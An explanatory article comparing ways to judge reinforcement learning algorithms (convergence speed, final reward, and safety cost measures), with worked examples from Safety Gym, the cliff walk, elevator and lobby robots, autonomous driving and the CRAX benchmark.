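# Judging reinforcement learning algorithms: convergence speed, final reward and safety metrics

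## What do convergence speed, final reward and safety metrics each measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated warehouse or a real kitchen. After each action it receives a number, the reward, which is high when things go well and low when they go badly. Over many attempts the agent shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Researchers who propose a new learning algorithm usually compare it with older ones by how quickly the agent learns and how much reward it collects once it has learned. Roboticists and safety researchers object that a delivery robot can learn fast, collect plenty of reward and still run into people. They also count collisions and spills, and they want those counts to matter when someone decides which algorithm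 is best.

### Reading a learning curve

The widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its charger. Training changes the robot's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose among these actions, such as "search while the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

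An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to finish. Suppose that for the can robot an episode is one morning's round. A robot that picks up nine cans and needs one rescue earns 9 − 3 = 6, and that sum is the return of the episode. (Many algorithms shrink the rewards that arrive later, but the plain sum is the simplest form of the return.)

At the start of training, the policy is close to random and returns are poor. Returns later rise and eventually stop rising. A learning curve plots average return against training steps, where a step is one action and the environment's response to it. The example below uses invented numbers.

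```
average
return
  20 |                              * * * * * * * * * * *  <- final reward
  16 |                    *         |
  12 |              *               |
   8 |          *                   |
   4 |      *                       |
   0 |*-----------------------------|--------------------
      0         1         2         3         4         5
                                    ^ convergence
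                 training steps (millions)
```

The final reward is the return at which the curve levels off, here 20. Convergence speed is read from the horizontal axis, as the number of steps the algorithm takes to reach that level. This algorithm took 3 million steps, so one that took 1 million would be the faster learner, whatever its final reward.

The height is easier to read than the distance. Real curves are jagged, and training runs of the same algorithm differ if they start from different random numbers, called seeds, so researchers usually average over several seeds and over the last part of training. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, calls convergence speed "an ill-defined measure" because many algorithms approach optimal behaviour without reaching it. The survey suggests either counting the steps until the agent is *nearly* optimal or measuring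 how good the agent is after a fixed number of steps. Both methods depend on a number the analyst chooses. On the curve above, an analyst who counts 80% of the plateau as near enough will report 2 million steps, while one who waits for the plateau itself will report 3 million. If two algorithms' curves cross, that choice can decide which one is reported as faster.

Final reward and convergence speed share a larger limitation, because both are read from a learning curve that tracks only reward. The can robot earns points for cans and loses them for flat batteries. Bumping into a desk or a colleague affects its return only through the time lost, so a careful robot and a reckless one could have the same learning curve.

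### Cost, a second signal

One remedy is to record unsafe events separately. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this as the standard approach and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments built around it. In Safety Gym, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a space that also contains dangerous zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The environment gives the agent the ordinary reward for progress on the task and also outputs a cost, which is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. A robot that spends forty steps of an episode inside a dangerous zone, and does nothing else unsafe, has an episode cost of 40.

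With two signals the designer can state a different problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the highest expected return among the policies that are safe enough:

> maximise E[*r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ]
>
> subject to E[*c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

Here *r* is the reward and *c* the cost at each step of an episode, E is the average over many episodes run with the same policy, and *d* is the cost limit, which a human picks. Ray and colleagues set *d* at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allowed an average of at most 25 unsafe steps per episode.

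Three invented policies illustrate the difference. Policy A has an average return of 20 and an average cost of 60, policy B has 14 and 22, and policy C has 9 and 3. A is best on return alone, but a cost limit of 25 rules it out and makes B the best. C is by far the safest, but the comparison deliberately gives it no credit for the extra margin, since B is also under the limit and collects more reward. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and the cost limit is supposed to mark that point. The mathematics does not determine whether a designer has put the limit in the right place.

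The limit applies to the average cost per episode. If nine episodes out of ten cost nothing and the tenth costs 250, the average is 25, and the policy meets a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants for designers who find this unacceptable. One caps the probability of a bad episode. For example, a rule that at most 5% of episodes may cost 100 or more would reject this policy, because 10% of its episodes cost 250. Another caps the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes.

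Simpler measures are available for a robot with a definite job. The collision rate is the share of episodes in which the robot hits something, and the spill rate is the share in which it spills what it carries. The safe success rate is the share in which it finishes the job with no safety event. Suppose a robot completes 90 of 100 coffee deliveries, but in 8 of those 90 it clips a chair or spills some coffee. Its plain success rate is 90%, and its safe success rate is 82%. These rates are easy to explain to a customer, but the collision rate treats an episode with one light touch the same as an episode with forty hard knocks. The summed cost would reflect the difference in the number of collisions, though not in their force.

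### Cost over a whole training run

Everything so far can describe a finished policy. But the agent also acts while it is learning, and it acts worst at the beginning, when it knows least. To measure what happens in that period Ray and colleagues use the cost rate:

> cost rate = all cost incurred during training ÷ all training steps

In the benchmark's experiments, the simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. An agent that incurred a cost of exactly 25, the limit, in every episode would have a total cost of 250,000 and a cost rate of 250,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.025. That rate is the benchmark's threshold for a training run that was acceptable on average.

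In a more realistic but still invented run, the agent incurs a cost of 100 per episode for the first 2,000 episodes, then learns to keep it to 10 for the remaining 8,000. The finished policy is well inside the limit, but the total cost of training is 200,000 + 80,000 = 280,000, which gives a cost rate of 0.028, over the limit. The average cost of 10 measures deployment-time safety, which is how safe the finished policy is in use, while the cost rate also covers the episodes in which the agent was still learning and so measures training-time safety.

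A longer run can lower the cost rate even as unsafe steps accumulate. If the run in the same example continues for another 10,000 episodes at a cost of 10 per episode, the rate falls to 380,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.019, well under the mark, even though the early accidents still happened and the agent has taken 100,000 more unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this and are cautious about comparing runs of very different lengths. They also acknowledge that a run whose cost varies wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. Finer measures of training harm exist, but they keep this one because it is easy to interpret and counts every unsafe step, including those of agents that are under the limit.

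### Walking along a cliff

A small example from Sutton and Barto's textbook shows the difference between training and deployment. An agent moves on a grid, which has 4 rows and 12 columns in the implementation in *Numerical Computing with Python*. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The squares between the two are a cliff. Every ordinary move earns −1, so shorter routes are better. A step into the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start.

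On such a grid, the shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff, and down again at the far end. It takes 13 moves, for a return of −13. A route along the top row takes 17 moves, for a return of −17.

Sutton and Barto run two classic algorithms on this task. Both keep a table with an estimate, for every square and every move, of the return that will follow. Both usually pick the move with the best estimate, but with a probability of 0.1 they pick a move at random, because an agent that never tries anything new cannot discover a better route. This 0.1 is the exploration rate. After each move the agent nudges the estimate for that move towards a target, and the two algorithms differ only in the target:

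- Q-learning uses the reward just received plus the estimate for the *best* move from the next square.
- Sarsa uses the reward just received plus the estimate for the move the agent *actually takes* from the next square, which is sometimes a random one.

This difference changes the route each algorithm learns. Q-learning values the squares along the cliff edge as if the agent will always make the best move from then on. Such an agent would never fall, so Q-learning settles on the 13-move path along the edge. Sarsa's estimates include the agent's random moves, some of which end in a fall when the agent is next to the cliff, so Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

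One step in ten is random, and a quarter of random steps go down, so an agent on the edge has roughly a 2.5% chance of falling at each step. Ten squares lie directly above the cliff, so the chance of crossing all ten without a fall is 0.975 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 78%. More than one crossing in five ends in a fall, which loses 100 points, while the detour along the top row loses only 4 extra points. As long as the agent keeps exploring, the detour therefore earns more reward on average. Consistent with this, Sutton and Barto find that Sarsa collects more reward per episode than Q-learning during learning, even though Q-learning learns the optimal path.

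So which algorithm is better? It depends on the measure.

| Measure | Better algorithm |
|---|---|
| Return while the agent is learning, exploration rate 0.1 | Sarsa |
| Falls while the agent is learning | Sarsa |
| Return of the learned path with exploration switched off | Q-learning (−13, against −17 for the top row) |
| Falls with exploration switched off | Neither; both paths reach the goal |
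| Final return if exploration fades out gradually during training | Neither; both end on the optimal path |

The table omits convergence speed because neither algorithm is clearly better on it here. With the exploration rate fixed at 0.1, the two algorithms settle on different paths, so the numbers of steps they take to plateau are not really comparable. Even for a single algorithm, there can be a trade-off between speed and final reward. Sutton and Barto also report the average return on the cliff task over the first 100 episodes and over 100,000 episodes, for a range of step sizes (the step size is how far each update moves an estimate). Sarsa does well in the long run only with a small step size, but its early results are then poor.

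The row on falls with exploration switched off comes from a perfectly predictable grid, where an agent that chooses to move right always moves right. A real robot's wheels slip. If they slipped downhill on one step in forty, the finished Q-learning policy would have the same 2.5% risk per step as before, but now in use, and the path that was optimal in the grid would be the wrong one to deploy.

### What the two sides disagree about

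One view is that convergence speed and final reward are enough. If falling off a cliff is bad, the designer can give it a reward of −100, as Sutton and Barto do, and the return then reflects the policy's safety. The other view is that safety events should count as part of success in their own right, alongside the return or ahead of it. Kaelbling and colleagues warned in 1996 that an algorithm that rushes towards the optimum may incur needlessly large penalties on the way, and that a slower one that gets more reward during learning might be preferable. They still expressed the harm in units of reward. Ray and colleagues measure it separately, and one of their rules for comparing agents ranks every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it, whatever their returns. Under that rule, policy A, with its return of 20 and its 60 unsafe steps per episode, ranks last of the three,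 although it has the highest return.

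## When are convergence speed and final reward enough?

The best argument for judging an algorithm by reward alone is that a designer can include harm in the reward as a penalty. Sutton, co-author of the textbook with the can-collecting robot, stated this idea in general form in 2004. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives as it acts. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, went further and proposed that intelligence itself serves to maximise reward.

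On this view, a collision is just another event with a reward penalty, like a fall in the cliff walk, so a ranking by final reward already reflects each agent's safety record.

A single number also makes algorithms easy to compare. Researchers can rank twenty of them without debating each time how many spilled coffees equal one fast delivery, because the designer settled that when writing the reward. Silver and colleagues write that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and aversion to risk (quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough*, the 2021 rebuttal by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues). They regard methods that keep several objectives separate as solutions to special cases.

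### A robot that has to get into an elevator

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning based Voice Interaction to Clear Path for Robots*, apply this reasoning to a delivery robot that has to enter an elevator while people stand in the way. The robot has nine seconds. It can steer around people, wait, or beep to ask them to move. The reward contains these prices:

| Event | Reward |
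|---|---|
| The robot gets in | 10, plus a small bonus for speed |
| Time runs out | −2 |
| The robot hits someone | −0.25 |
| The robot comes uncomfortably close to someone | between −0.1 and 0 |
| The robot beeps | −0.1 |
| Any other move | −0.01 (standing still is free) |

Ma and colleagues tested three navigation methods on 1,000 random cases. They reported how often the robot got in, hit someone or ran out of time, and also the average total reward, which they call "a comprehensive evaluation" because the reward function covers both safety and efficiency. With eight people in the elevator, the most crowded setting in their results, they found:

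| Method | Gets in | Times out | Hits someone | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA (hand-written collision avoidance) | 26% | 74% | 0% | 0.73 |
| SARL (learned) | 69% | 26% | 5% | 4.34 |
| NavFormer (learned, can beep) | 84% | 14% | 2% | 4.90 |

ORCA never hit anyone and has by far the lowest reward. Ranking it last may well be right, since a robot that misses three elevators out of four is not much use, but the ranking depends on the penalties chosen for collisions and timeouts. Compared with ORCA, SARL got in 43 more times per 100 attempts and hit someone 5 times, or roughly nine extra entries per collision. NavFormer had 29 extra entries per collision. A hotel that thinks bumping into a guest is worse than missing nine elevators should prefer ORCA to SARL, but it could not learn this from the average reward, in which the penalty for a collision is an eighth of the penalty for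 a timeout.

A collision ends the attempt, so under these penalties a robot in front of a blocked door loses less by bumping into someone (−0.25) than by waiting until time runs out (−2). The learned policies still collided rarely, presumably because getting in earns a far higher reward than either outcome. Ma and colleagues report collision rates alongside rewards, so readers can decide how much weight to give collisions.

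### Finding the right penalty

Ma and colleagues could have set a larger penalty for collisions, but Ray and colleagues doubt that a designer can know in advance how large it should be. The designer starts from a requirement, such as "at most one collision in fifty trips", but the reward function needs a number of points, and the designer has no way to convert one to the other that can be checked before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything. Ray and colleagues cite earlier experiments that ran into problems of this kind.

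A hypothetical delivery robot has three policies to choose from. Rushing through the lobby earns 100 points per trip for the delivery, but 10% of trips end in a collision. Going carefully earns 80 points, and 1% of trips end in a collision. Staying in the dock earns nothing and causes no collisions.

| Collision penalty | Rush | Go carefully | Stay in dock | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
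| 10 | 100 − 1 = 99 | 80 − 0.1 = 79.9 | 0 | Rush |
| 1,000 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 0 | Go carefully |
| 10,000 | 100 − 1,000 = −900 | 80 − 100 = −20 | 0 | Stay in dock |

With a penalty of 10, the reward accounts for harm, but the optimal policy still hits someone on one trip in ten. That policy also has the highest final reward in the table. Someone comparing the final rewards of robots trained with penalties of 10 and 1,000 would see 99 and 70, and might pick the wrong robot.

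The careful policy is optimal for any penalty between about 222 and 8,000. That range is wide, but the designer needs the collision rates to calculate it and can't measure them until the policies exist. If the lobby became twice as busy and both collision risks doubled, the range would drop to about 111 to 4,000, and a penalty of 5,000, which worked before, would keep the robot in its dock.

Even a penalty inside the range can stop learning. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points and the untrained robot, which can't steer, hits someone on half its trips. Each trip loses about 500 points on average, so the first improvement the robot finds is to stop going out. It may never practise the careful route that would have earned it 70 points.

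One reply is to let the algorithm find the penalty. Ray and colleagues tested algorithms that raise the penalty while the average cost is over the limit and lower it when the cost is under. The designer states the requirement as a limit, and training sets the penalty. This handles the tuning problem well, but it gives up much of the original position, because the algorithm now needs a cost signal separate from the reward. It also isn't perfectly reliable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that two algorithms with adaptive penalties swung back and forth around the limit, which they attributed to the penalty reacting late to violations.

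Separate cost functions can also be misspecified. Someone has to define what counts as unsafe, and if the definition leaves something out, an agent can be dangerous at zero cost. Ray and colleagues grant that this criticism has merit, but answer that "do not strike a human" is a useful cost whatever the robot's job is, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another. Using the critics' own premise, they add that if reward functions can describe as many goals as the reward hypothesis implies, then cost functions can describe a vast range of limits.

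### Can one number express the goal?

Ray and colleagues mostly worry about finding the right penalty, while Vamplew and colleagues argue that in some cases no right penalty exists. Policies A (return 20, cost 60), B (return 14, cost 22) and C (return 9, cost 3) from the previous section illustrate this point. If the designer subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.1 points for each unsafe step, A comes out best. At 0.2, B is best, with 14 − 4.4 = 9.6 against 8 for A and 8.4 for C. At 0.5, C is best.

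If B's return is 12 instead of 14, the best choice switches directly from A to C as the penalty rises past about 0.19 points per step, and B is not the best choice at any penalty. Yet under a cost limit of 25, B is still the best single policy, since A breaks the limit and C earns less. A robot that ran A on three days in eight and C on the rest would do slightly better on average, but it would take 60 unsafe steps per episode on its A days. Vamplew and colleagues describe the failure to select policies like B as a well-known weakness of weighted sums.

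Some goals have no exchange rate. A designer might compare policies by injuries first and use deliveries only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent such an ordering. They are right about the mathematics, but the limitation seems to matter little in practice. In the lobby example, every trip carries some risk, so this goal always selects the robot that stays in its dock, and few people would buy that robot.

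The nearest thing to a reply comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, who worked out exactly which goals a summed reward can express. They treat a goal as a ranking of everything that might happen to the agent, including gambles between outcomes. A reward function can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms:

- Completeness: the goal ranks every pair of options, if only as equally good.
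- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: if one option beats another, it still does after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse outcome there are odds at which a gamble on the two is exactly as good as a middling outcome.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two possible futures scales the difference between them by a fixed factor, and does nothing else.

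For a delivery robot, continuity means that some chance of injury is small enough to accept in exchange for a faster delivery. Anyone who lets a robot move among people has in effect accepted this tradeoff.

Bowling and colleagues show that a cost limit can violate independence and continuity. With the original A, B and C and a limit of 25, B on its own ranks above A, because A breaks the limit. But if the robot already runs C on three days out of four and the designer is choosing a policy for the fourth, A gives an average cost of 17.25 and an average return of 11.75, while B gives 7.75 and 10.25. Both plans meet the limit, so the one with A now ranks higher because of its higher return. A single reward cannot produce this reversal, since whichever of A and B scores higher alone also scores higher in the mix.

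This switch between A and B could count against cost limits or against the reward hypothesis. A defender of reward can say that a designer who switches has not decided how bad an unsafe step is. A safety engineer can answer that a limit allows a certain total amount of unsafe behavior, so it is reasonable to use whatever remains. Skalse and Abate agree with the safety engineer in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They offer proofs that no single reward that depends only on the current step can capture multi-objective and risk-averse tasks, and they conclude that the hypothesis is false. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts the hypothesis as usable, but argues that designers who adopt it should know that it rules out goals whose parts cannot be compared or traded off against each other.

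For someone choosing between algorithms, the tuning objection is probably the more serious of the two. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows why with a small argument. If the goal is for the agent to follow one particular policy, a suitable reward always exists: +1 when the agent takes the action that policy would take, and −1 otherwise. But the designer must already know the policy to write that reward down, which makes learning it unnecessary.

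### When has an algorithm converged?

Convergence speed has troubles that would remain even if everyone agreed on the reward. Dai and colleagues place convergence at the point on the return curve from which the variation within a given window stays below a set threshold. Here too the analyst picks the numbers. Suppose a researcher records the return every 100,000 steps and gets

> 5, 12, 17, 18, 18, 18, 19, 23, 26, 26, 26, 26, 26, 26

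With a threshold of 2 points and a window of three readings, the algorithm converged after 300,000 steps, at a return of about 17. With a window of six readings, the same run converged after 900,000 steps, at a return of 26.

Dai and colleagues also require the convergence point to satisfy the safety constraints. Suppose the reward curve flattens after 1 million steps, when the cost is still 40 against a limit of 25, and the cost falls below 25 only after 3 million steps. The ordinary definition puts convergence at 1 million steps, and theirs puts it at 3 million. An algorithm that never gets under the limit has no convergence speed by their definition. This seems a clear improvement, because an algorithm no longer gets credit for settling quickly on a policy that exceeds the limit.

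Convergence speed doesn't measure how often an algorithm breaks its constraint during training. Dai and colleagues compared seven algorithms on CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole, here while staying near its starting position. SHAC-Lag was the second fastest to converge within the constraint limit, at 2.32 million steps, but 46% of its updates close to the limit broke the constraint, the highest rate of the seven. CPO needed 6.72 million steps and broke the constraint in 6% of such updates. Their own algorithm, CGPO, converged fastest and had the lowest violation rate. Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good final policy. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, CPO has a convergence figure of 5.81 million steps even though it failed to find the best policy within the limit.

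### Four algorithms at one intersection

A curve that has flattened can also fall again. Xie and Liu (2026) measured the size of such a drop in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*. In their simulation, a car has to cross an intersection without traffic lights. Four other vehicles drive at constant speed, and between one and four of them cross the car's path. The car controls only how hard it accelerates or brakes. The reward subtracts points for straying from 5 metres per second and for being close to other vehicles.

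Xie and Liu judged four algorithms on five criteria: optimality, safety, training stability, training cost and decision cost. RCPI and FVI can use an exact model of the traffic, while DQN and D-DDPG learn only from driving. Xie and Liu trained each algorithm five times and saved copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at different stages of each run. From each run, they picked the checkpoint with the highest average reward on 500 starting situations and tested it on 4,000 others, for a total of 20,000 test drives per algorithm.

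| Algorithm | Reward gap to a near-optimal reference | Collisions in 20,000 drives | Drop from best to final checkpoints | Experiences needed to reach the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPI | 0.55 | 1 | 0.004 | 36.2 billion |
| D-DDPG | 9.92 | 26 | 0.946 | 55 million |
| DQN | 18.40 | 79 | 0.105 | 154 million |
| FVI | 20.98 | 20 | 0.356 | 446 million |

RCPI is best on reward, safety and stability. Below it, the order by reward and the order by collisions differ. DQN earns more reward than FVI and collides about four times as often. Xie and Liu explain that collisions are so rare that averaging over all drives dilutes them. The reward formula bears this out. A collision means coming within half a metre of another vehicle, and at that distance the reward subtracts about 385 points. At that minimum price, 79 collisions in 20,000 drives take only about 1.5 points off DQN's average,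 less than the 2.6 points by which DQN beats FVI. So the designers did price harm into the reward, fairly steeply, and the average still ranked the more dangerous of the two policies higher. (Whether 20 against 79 collisions over five training runs is a dependable difference is a separate, statistical question.)

The drop is the reward at the best checkpoint minus the average over the last ten, divided by the size of the reference's reward. D-DDPG has a drop of 0.946, so by the end of training its reward had fallen by almost the size of the reference's. It ranks second only when judged by its best checkpoint. Judging it that way is legitimate if the car will use a frozen copy of the policy, but Xie and Liu advise against D-DDPG for a car that keeps learning in use. Each of the five FVI runs also declined noticeably after its peak, although their average looks flat.

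Which algorithm converges fastest depends on whether training is measured in updates or experiences. RCPI came close to the reference after about 500,000 updates of its neural network, and it settled in fewer updates than the others. But its updates require much more data. To compute a single learning target, RCPI simulates a complete drive for each of the nine possible accelerations, while DQN and D-DDPG use one step of experience. RCPI needed about 660 times as many experiences as D-DDPG to reach its best policy, which makes it the slowest learner by that measure. This may not matter to a team with a good simulator, but a team collecting data on a road could not gather 36 billion experiences.

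Decision time matters less here because all four algorithms choose an action in under a quarter of a millisecond, while the optimiser that produced the reference takes about six minutes. Xie and Liu recommend RCPI for anyone with a reliable model and a large training budget. They recommend DQN when there is no such model and training must be stable, even though DQN had the most collisions. Since all four algorithms had some collisions, they also recommend a separate safety mechanism in the finished car, such as a short-range collision check.

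### Where the usual measures suffice

In board games such as Go, the objective is clear and losing hurts nobody, so final reward and convergence speed cover nearly everything a researcher wants to know, provided that everyone counts the same kind of step and reports the same kind of checkpoint. Much everyday research is similar. When a group compares two versions of an algorithm on one simulated task with one fixed reward, the learning curve usually shows which version learns better.

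Convergence speed and final reward can also be enough for a robot that works among people, but more conditions apply. The designer has to be willing to trade harm against performance at a fixed rate, with no hard cap. Accidents have to be common enough, or penalised heavily enough, to affect the average reward. Training has to take place where mistakes do no harm, usually in a simulator. Someone also has to check afterwards that the chosen penalty led to acceptable behaviour. Nkhumise (2026), in *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, considers it essential to watch the trained agent at work, because cumulative reward does not always reflect the behaviour its designers wanted. For collisions, the check means counting them, and reporting that count adds only one column to the results table.

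## What harm can a good learning curve hide?

Several teams have recorded both reward and unsafe events during the same training runs, so we can check what reporting safety alongside reward would have changed. Ray and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind for the Safety Gym benchmark, training five algorithms on 18 simulated obstacle courses.

### Eighteen obstacle courses

The courses combine three robots with the benchmark's three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Point, the simplest robot, moves on a flat plane with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate drives, so even going straight takes coordination. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

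Every course has dangerous circles on the floor, called hazards. Some courses add vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons or moving objects. Each of the three robots is paired with each of the three tasks in a sparse and a crowded version, which makes 18 courses. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Hazards are not physical obstacles, so a robot can drive through one without slowing down, and only the cost records it.

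The five algorithms work as follows:

- PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time.
- TRPO pursues the same aim, but sets an explicit limit on how far one update may move the policy.
- PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with the adaptive penalty described in the previous section.
- TRPO-Lagrangian adds the same kind of penalty to TRPO.
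- CPO calculates afresh at every update how much weight the cost needs if the new policy is to stay within the limit.

PPO and TRPO received no information about which steps were unsafe. Ray and colleagues ran every algorithm on every course with three seeds, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. They then divided each result by PPO's result on the same course, so PPO always scores 1. The violation column compares how far each algorithm exceeds the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. If PPO ends at 65, it is 40 over the limit, and an algorithm that ends at 45 is 20 over and scores 0.5.

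| Algorithm | Return | Violation at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The higher an algorithm's return, the higher its cost rate. Choosing by return alone would favor TRPO, which has the worst result in both of the other columns (though its cost rate is practically the same as PPO's). The two Lagrangian algorithms kept to the limit about as well as this measure can show, since it counts small excesses over the limit but not small margins under it. Their returns were at least two thirds lower than PPO's. CPO is designed to respect the limit throughout training, yet it ended with 59% of PPO's excess, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. Which of the five is best depends on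 how one weighs the columns.

The averages hide large differences between robots. On the Point courses, CPO earned as much reward as PPO (1.005) at about half the cost rate (0.514), so roughly half of PPO's unsafe steps there seem to have added no reward. On the Doggo courses, PPO learned to walk and collect reward, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian one of 0.054. PPO-Lagrangian's overall return of 0.24 is therefore an average of about 0.36 on each of the two simpler robots and zero on Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian's return also differed with crowding, at 0.354 on the sparse courses and 0.126 on the crowded ones.

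Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that better settings may exist, so these numbers don't establish how much reward an agent must give up to be safe. A more basic objection from defenders of reward as a metric is that PPO and TRPO drove through the hazards because their reward didn't penalize it. Subtracting the cost from the reward might have changed the results in the table.

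### Equal rewards, unequal costs

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran that missing comparison in *CRAX*. Their simulator runs on a graphics processor, which made it practical to train for 500 million steps per run with ten seeds per algorithm. They estimate that the whole set of experiments takes two weeks on one processor, compared with nearly a year using the most widely used older benchmark.

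CRAX has eight main tasks. In three of them, a Point robot collects goals, pushes a block or drives in circles. In the next three, a robot arm reaches for a target among flat hazards, a two-legged walker has to place its feet between hazard zones, and a six-legged spider walks with certain feet off the ground. In the last two, a humanoid moves forward under a speed limit or under a low ceiling. The cost limit is again 25 per episode.

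The algorithm that answers the complaint is PPOCost, which is PPO with every unit of cost subtracted from the reward. PPOLag is a short name for PPO-Lagrangian. PPOSauté lets the agent observe how much of its cost allowance is left, and FOCOPS restricts each update much as TRPO does while keeping the expected cost bounded. These are their results on the easiest versions of two tasks:

| Algorithm | Collecting goals: reward | Collecting goals: cost | Pushing a block: reward | Pushing a block: cost |
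|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | 64.5 | 227.7 |
| PPOCost | 27.1 | 10.2 | 26.9 | 150.8 |
| PPOSauté | 33.9 | 94.0 | 41.7 | 244.3 |
| PPOLag | 34.3 | 24.9 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 64.3 | 24.4 |

PPO and FOCOPS end the pushing task with rewards only 0.2 points apart, but PPO's safety cost is more than nine times as high. PPOSauté and PPOLag earn nearly the same reward for collecting goals, but their costs are 94.0 and 24.9, respectively. A researcher who compared only final rewards would miss these differences in safety.

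Subtracting the cost from the reward, as PPOCost does, helped on one task and not much on the other. On the goal-collecting task, PPOCost kept its cost below the limit and earned 7 points less than PPOLag. On the block-pushing task, the same penalty per unit of cost left its cost at six times the limit. This is the same calibration problem as in the elevator and lobby examples. PPOCost kept to the limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, but on only three at the second level and two at the third. Tomilin and colleagues used the same penalty throughout, so a designer might still find a good one for each task by trial and error.

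An algorithm that causes more harm may also gain little extra reward. Tomilin and colleagues traced one episode of goal collecting in which PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, an algorithm that switches from improving reward to reducing cost whenever cost is over the limit, went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

Their tuning experiments also suggest that the gap between safe and unsafe algorithms isn't fixed. They shortened PPOLag's training to 300 million steps, used three seeds, and tightened the limit on policy updates from 0.3 to 0.1. Its reward for pushing the block rose from 25.3 to 81.2, more than unconstrained PPO earned in the main experiment, while its cost stayed just under 25. They did not include PPO in this tuning, and it might have improved too, but a researcher who had tested only the default setting would have concluded that safety requires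 giving up more than half of the reward on this task.

### Faster learning and more violations

Final rewards and final costs leave out how each algorithm got there. For four of the algorithms, Tomilin and colleagues also measured learning speed and excess cost over the whole of training:

> reward efficiency = area under the reward curve ÷ (length of training × best final reward on the task)
>
> cumulative violation = area of the cost curve above the limit ÷ (length of training × limit)

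Reward efficiency avoids having to decide when a curve has converged. Suppose the best final reward on a task is 100. An algorithm that reaches 80 immediately and stays there has an efficiency of 0.8, while one that gets no reward for the first half of training and 100 from then on has an efficiency of 0.5. The measure mixes speed with the level reached, so a fast learner can outscore one with a higher final reward. It also depends on which algorithms are compared, because the best final reward is taken from among them (leaving out unconstrained PPO).

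Cumulative violation is the average overshoot as a fraction of the limit. If the limit is 25 and a run has a cost of 75 per episode for the first tenth of training and 15 afterwards, its average cost is 7.5 + 13.5 = 21, so the run is acceptable by the cost rate. Its cumulative violation is 0.1 × 50 ÷ 25 = 0.2, because later episodes below the limit do not cancel the earlier excess. Extending the run at a cost of 15 would still lower this figure, because it is averaged over the whole run.

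The four algorithms were PPOLag, FOCOPS, PPOPID and P3O. PPOPID adjusts its penalty based on the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing, using the kind of controller that keeps a machine at a set temperature. P3O raises its penalty step by step while the policy is over the limit.

P3O had the highest mean efficiency, 0.59, against 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID, and it learned faster than both of them on five of the eight tasks. It also had the highest or joint-highest cumulative violation on every task except driving in circles. On two tasks, the walker's path and the humanoid's low ceiling, no algorithm went over the limit, so all of them tied at zero. P3O therefore had the highest cumulative violation outright on at most five tasks.

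The humanoid with a speed limit is the clearest case. In the easiest version, the humanoid incurs a cost whenever it moves faster than 1.41 metres per second.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost (limit 25) | Over the limit during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes, with an average excess of more than 25 |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

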